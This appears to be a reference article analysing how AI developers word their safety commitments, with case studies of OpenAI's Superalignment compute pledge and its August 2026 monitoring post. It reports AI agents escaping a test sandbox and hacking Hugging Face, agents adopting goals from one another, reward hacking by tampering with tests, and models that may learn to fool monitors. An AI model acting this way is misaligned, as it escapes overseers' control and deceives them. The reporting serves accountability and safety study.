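# How AI developers announce safety research commitments, and what the announcements are worth

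## What AI developers announce about safety research, and where

AI developers' safety commitments are public promises to study, measure or reduce the harm their systems could do. Companies make them in blog posts, policy documents, pledges to governments and, recently, stock market filings. The commitments vary greatly in how specific they are. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which ChatGPT's maker OpenAI published in August 2026, says, "We are continuing to invest aggressively in alignment research." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, "We will develop and publish a policy proposal" on how governments can help outside evaluators see more of what goes on inside AI companies, with a target date of 15 December 2026.

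From 16 December, anyone can look for Anthropic's proposal and check whether it covers the points Anthropic listed, which are how evaluators get their funding, what access they need and what protects their independence. That check won't show whether the proposal is good, and writing a proposal is far easier than solving a research problem. OpenAI's sentence can't be checked in this way because it gives no sum, baseline or date. Even a reader who learned next year that OpenAI had halved its alignment budget would have trouble showing that the sentence was false. This comparison of two sentences is weak evidence about the companies themselves, since OpenAI included several precise figures in the same post and the 19 October 2026 version of Anthropic's roadmap contains no deadline for alignment research.

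### The basic terms

Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are others. The group is small, partly because developing these models is expensive. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion in 2025 on the computing and cloud capacity to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

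Safety research is research meant to find or reduce the harm AI systems could do. For example, OpenAI (2023) described a test of its model GPT-4 in an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Before releasing the model, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources on its own. Early versions did badly, and the centre judged that GPT-4 was unlikely to manage it. Work on protecting models from theft, or on stopping people from misusing them, also counts as safety research. Some writers define safety more narrowly. In the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, "AI model safety" covers only whether the systems themselves behave truthfully, reliably and as people intend. A company that reports doing more on "safety" could therefore mean either the broad or the narrow sense.

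Alignment is the part of safety research that aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. One problem it addresses is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the task is to repair a faulty program and the grader is a set of software tests, the model may earn full marks by tampering with the tests instead of repairing the program. If that works, training will strengthen the tampering. Alignment researchers look for ways to detect this behavior and stop rewarding it.

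Preparedness means tracking dangerous capabilities in AI models and having safeguards ready before those capabilities emerge. It concerns what a model can do, whatever its inclinations, because even a perfectly obedient model could help a user break into a power station if it had the skill. OpenAI also uses the word as the name of a policy and a team. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the highest level of cyberattack capability in the company's policy. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules before it had settled the question.

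### The documents

A founding charter states a company's purpose. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, citing an article in TIME, reports that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition matters because OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told TIME that he expected the company to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. Staff and critics can quote such a charter to management, but it doesn't set specific tasks or deadlines.

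Companies make most announcements in blog posts, which they can publish within days of an event and in whatever form they like. Posts labelled as safety news cover much more than safety research, as OpenAI's *Safety* news page illustrates. Nine entries dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026 include a cybersecurity product, new protections for teenagers, a revision of the Model Spec (OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave) and a post on how the company detects misaligned models.

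Some announcements introduce a new team. In 2023 OpenAI set up Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI reasoned that existing alignment techniques depend on people judging what a model does, and that people will be unable to judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, run it on a large amount of computing power, and solve the problem of aligning such systems within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by June 2023. It added a second team, Preparedness, that October. Other announcements introduce purely advisory bodies, such as the "Frontier Risk Council" of security practitioners that OpenAI planned in December 2025, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice (Coulton, 2025).

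A team makes a promise look solid because it has a name and people in it, but it is easy to rearrange. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team the month before, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson says that the team still exists and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation, since a company can move people and keep the team's name.

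In a safety framework, a developer sets out which safeguards must be in place when a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Writing this down early lets the company decide what caution requires before it has a finished model waiting for release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company tracks only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either sudden or irreversible. Under the policy itself, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. Anthropic's counterpart is its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI deliberately avoided the phrase "responsible scaling", reasoning that better algorithms can make a model much more capable without greatly increasing its scale.

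A research agenda is a looser kind of announcement, in which the developer names the problems it means to work on and the methods it will use, usually without deadlines. The guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026 for reinforcement learning come close to one. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include penalising models that exploit their test environment, recording what AI agents do in storage that nobody can edit, and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders so that the model does not learn to disguise it. OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It describes them as an "aspirational north star", so failing to produce them would not clearly break a commitment.

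A dated roadmap sets target dates for a developer's safety research goals. Anthropic's is the main example, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section on it. Anthropic warns that the goals may change and keeps a public log of the changes.

A system card is the safety report that a developer issues with a model, and it describes work already done. OpenAI has described its purpose as telling readers what affects the system's behaviour, especially where that matters for responsible use. System cards typically include results from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system do harm. Before releasing GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI had testers put questions about weapons of mass destruction both to the model and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI concluded that the model alone was not enough to build a weapon, but that in some cases it cut the research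 time by several hours. If a developer has promised to test its models, the system card is usually the first place to look for the tests.

In a joint pledge, several developers agree to the same text, often with a government as host. The voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others made at the White House in July 2023 are the best known. Anthropic says on its web page about how it is meeting such pledges that their requirements overlap considerably. A company that has signed two of them may therefore take on very few new obligations by signing a third.

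The law partly determines what developers put in legal filings. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to that document, the older Preparedness Framework stays in force alongside it, may define catastrophic risk differently, and does not depend on the amounts of computing power at which legal duties begin. A reference to "OpenAI's framework" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the document.

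The other important filing is the prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, in a notice that followed a securities rule and contained little beyond that fact and some disclaimers. The full prospectus became public on 26 October. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that it runs to 400 pages, with more than 90 on risks, including catastrophic or existential harm to society. A risk section warns buyers of what could go wrong, but it does not commit the company to doing anything about the dangers it lists. The prospectus does contain a few promises, such as $200 million for studying the economic effects of AI, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports.

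### The audiences

Developers state some of their reasons for publishing, and others are easy to guess from who the readers are, though nobody outside a company can see its motives.

Anthropic's published roadmap is also meant to influence the company's own departments, which is the first reason Anthropic gives for it. Many of the goals require different parts of the company to work together, and Anthropic hopes that publishing them will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments cooperate. Presumably, once a date is public, a department that holds back its engineers risks embarrassing the whole company. Anthropic believes that its Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect on an earlier set of stricter safeguards, the ASL-3 protections, but an outsider cannot compare the result with what Anthropic would have done without a public commitment. Employees also see more of the roadmap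 than the public does, because Anthropic gives the unredacted version to all full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company.

Recruits also matter, because people who work on AI safety can change employers. Anthropic began in 2021 when researchers worried about safe development left OpenAI. An ambitious project led by a well-known scientist probably helps a company attract and keep such people. Customers have more practical concerns, because they put the models into their own systems and are affected by any later changes to the safeguards. Anthropic names customers and policymakers among those who should know where safety practice is heading.

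A developer addressing investors has to disclose the dangers and also look like a sound business. Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that investors' most immediate concern is whether misbehaving models will stop the company from growing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, compared the prospectus with Anthropic's other statements and found its tone subdued. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down what Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. The prospectus also contains ninety pages of risks, which is compatible with a subdued tone. Together, they suggest that a single document is a poor guide to a company's view of the danger, especially one that its lawyers wrote for buyers of shares.

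Rivals read developers' safety announcements, and developers want them to. Safety work takes time and computing power, so a company that does it alone may fall behind. Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish their own roadmaps. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* summarises a September 2026 statement in which Altman hoped that other labs would build on OpenAI's safety cases and admitted that such measures slow progress.

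A developer may want governments to adopt rules it can accept, and may want to help write them. Altman welcomed a federal framework with the same safety requirements for the whole industry, but added that companies need not wait for one. Some publications address officials directly. For the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a voluntary reporting scheme, OpenAI described how more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had probed its model GPT-4o before launch. Anthropic, however, warned investors that its public positions on AI safety could bring political backlash.

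Developers also want the public's trust. OpenAI lists building trust among the aims of its Preparedness Framework, and Altman wrote that people deserve assurance that AI companies will act responsibly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, set a stricter standard. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

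### Timeline

- **July 2023:** OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies make voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- **19 September 2023:** Anthropic issues the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- **26 October 2023:** OpenAI presents its Superalignment and Preparedness teams in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit.
- **December 2023:** OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework.
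- **15 April 2025:** OpenAI revises the Preparedness Framework.
- **24 February 2026:** Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect, with a section on the Frontier Safety Roadmap.
- **28 May 2026:** OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators.
- **18 August 2026:** OpenAI announces a temporary slowdown in scaling and continued investment in alignment research.
- **October 2026:** Anthropic adds two dated policy goals to its roadmap on the 19th and makes its prospectus public on the 26th.
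- **18 November 2026:** OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* appears, an account of the company's safeguards from training to deployment.

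## How to tell how specific a commitment is

A commitment is specific if an outsider could tell whether the developer had broken it. The specificity count is a rough measure of this, devised for this reference and with no official standing. A statement gets one point for each of these eight things it specifies: who will act, what they will do, how much, by when, on what condition, by what test, where they will report the result, and how they can get out of it.

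### The eight elements

The word "we" is usually specific enough about who will act, because it makes the company answerable even if it names no team. OpenAI's post of 18 August 2026 left open who would act when it called keeping advanced systems aligned a challenge "the whole field will need to address". If the field fails, no particular company has broken its word. A promise to publish a technical report makes clear what the company will do, whereas OpenAI's stated intention to "involve external organizations" could describe either a three-month audit or a single phone call.

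OpenAI wrote in the same post that its new monitoring takes "meaningful compute", which could be almost any amount, but then gave a figure someone could check, roughly 20% of the computing power under monitoring. A calendar date lets readers tell when a commitment is late, and Anthropic's policy proposal has a deadline of 15 December 2026. OpenAI gave no such date in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, its December 2025 post about a planned advisory council, where it wrote that it would share more on the council "soon".

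A commitment's condition is what triggers the duty. OpenAI requires its new monitoring when it uses tools to train or evaluate a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a reader knows which models the rule covers. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, as saying that the company's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", which doesn't specify which level triggers which requirement.

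If a commitment is specific, testers can find out whether the developer has met it. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that a break-in at one service does not, by itself, open a route to the internet. Testers can check this by breaking into one service and seeing how far they get. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of its most dangerous models, but testers can't tell from that phrase alone what to try.

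A promise of "a forthcoming blog post" is more specific than a promise to "share more of what we learn" because readers know where the company will report. An exit clause is specific if it states who may change the commitment and on what grounds. For example, a developer could write that only its board may postpone a report and that the board must publish its reasons. OpenAI began its account of who receives urgent alerts with "In our current implementation", so it can change the arrangement at any time and for any reason.

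A commitment gets no point for exit terms if the developer doesn't mention any, because companies do revise promises that had no exit clause, and readers can't know in advance what a company will accept as an excuse.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a much broader measure. Graders mark a framework from A to F on each of seven criteria, which are backed by 21 indicators. The criterion closest to the specificity count is transparency, which covers whether the language is precise and whether the developer omits essentials such as the pass mark for a safety test. Graders are meant to penalise vagueness because readers can interpret an imprecise commitment differently. A separate indicator covers who is responsible for carrying out the framework.

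Most of the rubric covers things the count doesn't measure, such as whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company has the staff and money to follow it, and whether outsiders audit the result. A framework could therefore score eight out of eight on every sentence and still deserve an F for credibility. The rubric also takes longer to use, since Alaga and colleagues suggest surveying experts (preferably more than 20), holding workshops, or sending in auditors with access to confidential information. One reader can apply the specificity count to a sentence in a few minutes, which makes it better suited to blog posts. Neither method gives more weight to the most important elements, a limitation that Alaga and colleagues acknowledge in their rubric.

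A review done before the 2023 AI Safety Summit compared company statements with 42 safety practices proposed by the British government. This measures how many of the practices a company mentions, but a company could mention all 42 and be vague about each one.

### What the verbs do

A company that writes "we require" is claiming that a rule is in force now. The claim is false if staff are free to ignore the rule, and someone with access to the company could already find that out. But the company can repeal the rule at any time without breaking its word, unless it has also promised to keep the rule.

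"We will" is a plain promise. If the company doesn't do what it said, it has broken that promise, whatever its reasons. But if the promise has no date, the company can always say that it hasn't happened yet.

"We plan to" and "we intend to" describe a company's current intentions. If managers change the plan a week later, the original sentence was still true. Most readers would still feel misled, so a company that uses these phrases gets much of the goodwill of a promise while committing to less.

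"We aim to" introduces a target that the company expects to miss sometimes. It can be quite informative if followed by a number that people can compare with later results. "We are investing in" describes an activity without setting a minimum, which is the problem with OpenAI's sentence about alignment research.

A small change of verb can change what a commitment requires. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who recommend safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. This wording allows for decisions that the group never reviews. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI intended this or drafted the sentence loosely.

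Journalists often make commitments sound firmer than the company did. OpenAI wrote in August that its teams "are expected to pause" a suspicious activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. eWeek reports that the company immediately halts the process, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* likewise reports that the run stops. Expecting staff to pause an activity is a weaker commitment than guaranteeing that it will stop, so the company's own wording is a better basis for judging whether it kept its word.

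The tense of a commitment matters as much as its verb. A company that misdescribes its present practice has said something false, but one that breaks a promise may have been sincere when it made it. An inspector can check a claim about present practice on the day the company makes it, but has to wait to see whether the company keeps a promise.

Claims about practice can also be true and still mislead. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that monitoring had "long been an important part" of how it develops models. A month earlier, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models had escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its monitors for misaligned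 behaviour were not running in those tests. Monitoring could be important at OpenAI in general even if it was absent where the company most needed it. OpenAI also said in August that the earlier monitoring had not covered every run with tools, which was more useful than the general claim.

Some documents set a standard to judge models against, without describing present practice or making a promise. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, it wrote that models should minimise harm and be open about what they don't know. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, so it would be a mistake to quote the Model Spec as a description of how they behave.

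### OpenAI's post of 18 August 2026

OpenAI published the post four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face incident. The post contains reports of OpenAI's practices, an estimate, an operating target and several promises, often within a few lines of each other.

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release was already over when the company announced it, so the announcement was a report of practice. OpenAI could no longer back out of the pause, but outsiders couldn't check that it had happened as described. thezvi distinguished it from two ongoing pauses, one affecting the less secure work on Astra and the other the company's largest planned training run, which was on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI gave no length for either ongoing pause.

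The figure of roughly 20% is a measured estimate of the compute that monitoring adds, as a share of the inference compute being monitored. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual increase. Other coverage left out that the figure applies only to monitored compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described monitoring as taking "a fifth of the machine", and eWeek wrote of a fifth of an advanced computing cluster.

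OpenAI did not promise to keep spending 20% on monitoring. Doing the same monitoring for 5% would be an improvement and would not breach a commitment. The 20% of compute that OpenAI offered its Superalignment team in 2023 was a pledge, and it is unrelated to the monitoring figure.

OpenAI's operating target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces something concerning. The target therefore doesn't cover misbehaviour that the system misses. After an alert, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity, so an hour could pass between detection and pause even if everyone is on schedule.

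OpenAI has since published results that readers can compare with the target. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the system flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents got out. Both times are measured from the escape, a stricter starting point than the target's. But one real case and one replay are too few to show how often OpenAI meets the target, and, as Diario TI notes, OpenAI conducted the replay itself and nobody has published an independent validation.

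The promises are the only statements in the post to which the full count applies.

| What OpenAI said it would do | Elements settled | Count | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical report on the incident "in the coming weeks" | Who, what, by when, where | 4 | Published on 26 August |
| Give more details of the monitoring system in "a forthcoming blog post" | Who, what, where | 3 | Apparently published on 29 October |
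| Share "substantially more" about alignment research "in the near future" | Who, what | 2 | Several publications, with no baseline to judge them by |
| "Evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment | Who, what | 2 | No new version found |
| "Involve external organizations" | Who | 1 | Some involvement |

Some of these scores are debatable. "In the coming weeks" gets a point because nine months would clearly be late, even though people could argue about nine weeks. "In the near future" gets none because companies have used such phrases for periods of a year or more. A published report also counts as settling where OpenAI will report, because the report itself is the evidence. A stricter reader might give the technical report a three.

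OpenAI delivered that report eight days after the post, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It had first promised the report a little over five weeks earlier, on 21 July, when its first notice about the incident said "in the coming weeks" (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the report is 37 pages long, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although its own timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had never said how much an outside analysis would cover.

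OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) came out ten weeks after the August post and seems to be the promised account of the monitoring system. Because the word "forthcoming" sets no deadline, there is no way to say whether the paper was late.

The promise about alignment research is harder to judge. In its August summary, OpenAI identified four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident, including agents adopting goals from one another. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes an article of 3 December in which OpenAI explained how it measures alignment and discussed the problem of models that notice they are being tested. Both publications are substantial, but whether they amount to "substantially more" depends on what OpenAI would have published anyway, which only OpenAI knows.

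RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood took part in a three-week test of OpenAI's safety systems and found several weaknesses, so external organisations were really involved. METR and Redwood's analysis of the July incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI kept its August promise, because OpenAI was already working with both groups by 29 July.

The revised Preparedness Framework is the clearest gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, assessed Astra under the existing version, and a limited search of news coverage up to 4 December found no revised version. OpenAI is not in breach, because it never gave a date for the revision.

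OpenAI kept its most specific promises most clearly, but five promises from one post can't show that specificity makes delivery more likely. The technical report was probably close to finished when OpenAI wrote the August post, and it's easy to be precise about work that is nearly done. OpenAI's choice of verbs was a worse guide to what it delivered. It wrote that it "will" evolve its Framework, but there was no visible result three and a half months later. It published several pieces of alignment research after saying only that it "planned" to share more.

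### Specificity and ambition

The specificity count does not measure ambition, which is how much a commitment would change if the developer kept it, compared with what the developer would have done anyway. This invented commitment settles all eight elements but would make nobody safer: "If we release a model this year, our head of communications will publish two articles about safety on our blog by 31 December, each at least 500 words long by our website's word counter, unless our board postpones them and explains why." OpenAI's promise to revise its Framework scores two, but the revision could affect every model the company trains.

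A weaker promise can get a higher count. OpenAI's July notice said that the technical report would follow "once the review is complete", and the August post dropped that condition. The July wording scores five and the August wording four, but the August promise is stronger because OpenAI could no longer excuse a delay by saying that its review was still under way. A high count means that readers know the terms, which may still favor the developer.

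A developer can promise to run an experiment by June, because it controls its staff and computers, but it can't promise what the experiment will find. Alaga and colleagues advise graders to ask whether the science and technology needed for a commitment exist yet, or will exist by the time the developer needs them. OpenAI's 2023 goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years was specific and ambitious, but nobody knew whether it was achievable. Such a deadline also tempts a company to relax its definition of success as the date approaches.

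A developer that promises only activities can complete every experiment on its list and learn nothing useful. It can partly address this by also committing in advance to a measure of success. For example, it might promise to test three methods of catching deceptive models by June and to publish the share of planted lies that each method caught. It would keep this promise even if all three methods failed, but the public would find out that they had failed.

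### The case for flexible wording

Developers can reasonably argue for leaving some details open, because they are writing rules for systems that do not exist yet, and a safeguard that looks right today may turn out to be useless or harmful. In an exchange quoted by thezvi, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, asked what OpenAI does after its monitors catch an agent misbehaving in training. He suggested that if the company removes that agent's run and continues training, it may be selecting for models that are better at fooling the monitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed to be worked out and that the company was trying to be careful. A promise to remove every such run would have sounded firmer than his answer, but it might have made the models more deceptive.

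Alaga and colleagues support part of this argument. They want companies to revise their safety frameworks as evidence comes in. But they add that a framework should ideally state the conditions under which it is valid and the points at which the developer must update it before going further. A developer that follows this advice can still change its methods.

If requirements vary with risk, as Glaese remarked, that is a good reason to state the conditions under which each one applies. OpenAI has shown that it can do this by tying its monitoring to models at least as capable as Sol, and its strictest security to work with Astra and other cyber models.

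On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and adjust them as confidence in safety techniques improves, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal gives a reason for flexibility and a possible measure, which is more than most flexible statements offer. But People Matters doesn't report a figure for the first limit or say who would decide that confidence had improved. Without those details, a company could loosen the limit whenever it felt more confident.

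The argument from uncertainty is weakest for dates and places of publication. Scientific uncertainty may prevent OpenAI from knowing what its next Preparedness Framework should contain, but the company could still have committed to publishing the new version by the end of the year or publishing its reasons for the delay. A deadline might have tempted OpenAI to rush, but the right to postpone with an explanation would have removed most of that pressure. Readers would have known to expect either the new version or an explanation by the end of December.

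## Pledges of computing power and money

The best-known pledge of compute or money to safety research, OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute, led to a dispute that nobody outside the company can settle. Such pledges should be among the easiest safety commitments to check, because a developer can decide how many chips and dollars its research gets and count them afterwards.

### The Superalignment pledge

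The promise comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, a post by Leike and Sutskever dated 5 July 2023. OpenAI called its four-year goal of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people, incredibly ambitious and admitted that it might fail. It added in a footnote that success would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved, so OpenAI's own judgment would not be enough.

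OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the goal. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). By comparison, a fifth of Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 would be about $1.5 billion, although a fifth of OpenAI's compute in mid-2023 was probably worth much less.

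OpenAI was less clear about who would receive the compute. At the top of the post, it mentioned the new team and the 20% in one sentence and dedicated the compute to "this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and said it expected many other teams to contribute.

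The pledge scores three on the specificity count, for who, what and by when. It doesn't score for how much, because OpenAI promised a fifth of a total it didn't disclose. OpenAI also didn't mention a test of whether it had kept the pledge, a place where it would report its spending, any conditions or a way to withdraw.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned its members. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that he believed safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

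A few days later Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never got anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team received its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned this team down. According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

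Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman and Altman later returned to his job. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would make the boardroom fight a less convincing explanation.

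These people spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Members of a team that has just closed may also be bitter. But Leike made part of the same complaint under his own name, writing that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team still published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that its more ambitious ideas stalled.

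### OpenAI's later account

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). OpenAI answered yes, so it did not have to give a percentage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the reply. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that he said the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the pledge to cover safety work across the company. Altman repeated the pledge on 1 August, promising at least 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced.

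The 2023 post supports only part of this. OpenAI wrote that many teams would contribute, so it can fairly deny that it promised all the compute to one team. But it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than safety. It described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer and on problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. All of that work could count as "safety efforts". If the existing work already used a lot of compute, OpenAI could have met the 2024 version of the pledge without giving superintelligence research any more compute.

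In April 2026 the New Yorker published an estimate of how much computing power the team had received. Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation puts it at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. This fits what Kahn's sources told him, but the two reports may not be independent. Few people would have known the team's budget, so both publications may have spoken to some of the same people.

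### What 20% could have meant

AI companies add computing power so quickly that a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 could soon be a tiny part of what it has. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year of the pledge and tripled that amount every year. This growth rate is illustrative and doesn't come from OpenAI. The company would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in successive years, or 4,000 in total. The table shows how much of this would go to alignment under three interpretations of the pledge.

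| What OpenAI promised | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. Even the team apparently didn't know which interpretation was right. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

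These readings of the pledge differ more when compute grows faster. If OpenAI's compute had stayed at 100 units a year, promising 20 units every year would be the same as promising 20% of each year's compute. If its compute had doubled every year instead of tripling, its four-year total would have been 1,500 units, and the smaller promises in the table would be about 5.3% and 1.3% of that total.

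The phrase "secured to date" seems to rule out a pledge of 20% of each year's compute, because it covers only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But "secured" is also ambiguous, since a company that has signed a contract for chips to arrive in two years has arguably secured them already. If OpenAI had such contracts and meant to include them, the amount it promised could be far larger than 80 units.

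Many people understood the pledge in its most generous sense. The South China Morning Post's headline described the project as using up a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. The senators asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", and Altman's post of August 2024 also left out the words "secured to date". Anyone who read only that post would expect something like the 800 units, though under the 2023 wording OpenAI might have to provide only 20.

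The New Yorker's estimate of 1% to 2% doesn't show that OpenAI kept its promise, even though it is close to the 2% in the table. The 2% is an average over four years of rapid growth, and the team existed for only part of the first year. In that year, it should have received 20 units of compute out of 100, or 5 if OpenAI was spreading a smaller amount evenly over the four years. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, the team received one or two units.

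OpenAI could still argue that it intended to provide most of the compute later. The 2023 plan gives this some support, since OpenAI wanted to build its automated alignment researcher before using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team's 25 people may also have had little use for a fifth of the company's chips in their first few months. But the team asked for more compute than it got, and OpenAI shut it down with more than three years of the pledge remaining.

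Those four years end in July 2027, so on a strict reading of the pledge, OpenAI still has time to provide the compute through whichever teams now work on the problem. The reporting is strong evidence that OpenAI let down the Superalignment team and fell short of the expectations it had created. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its published pledge, because the wording allowed it to give the team almost no compute in the first year.

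### Making a compute pledge checkable

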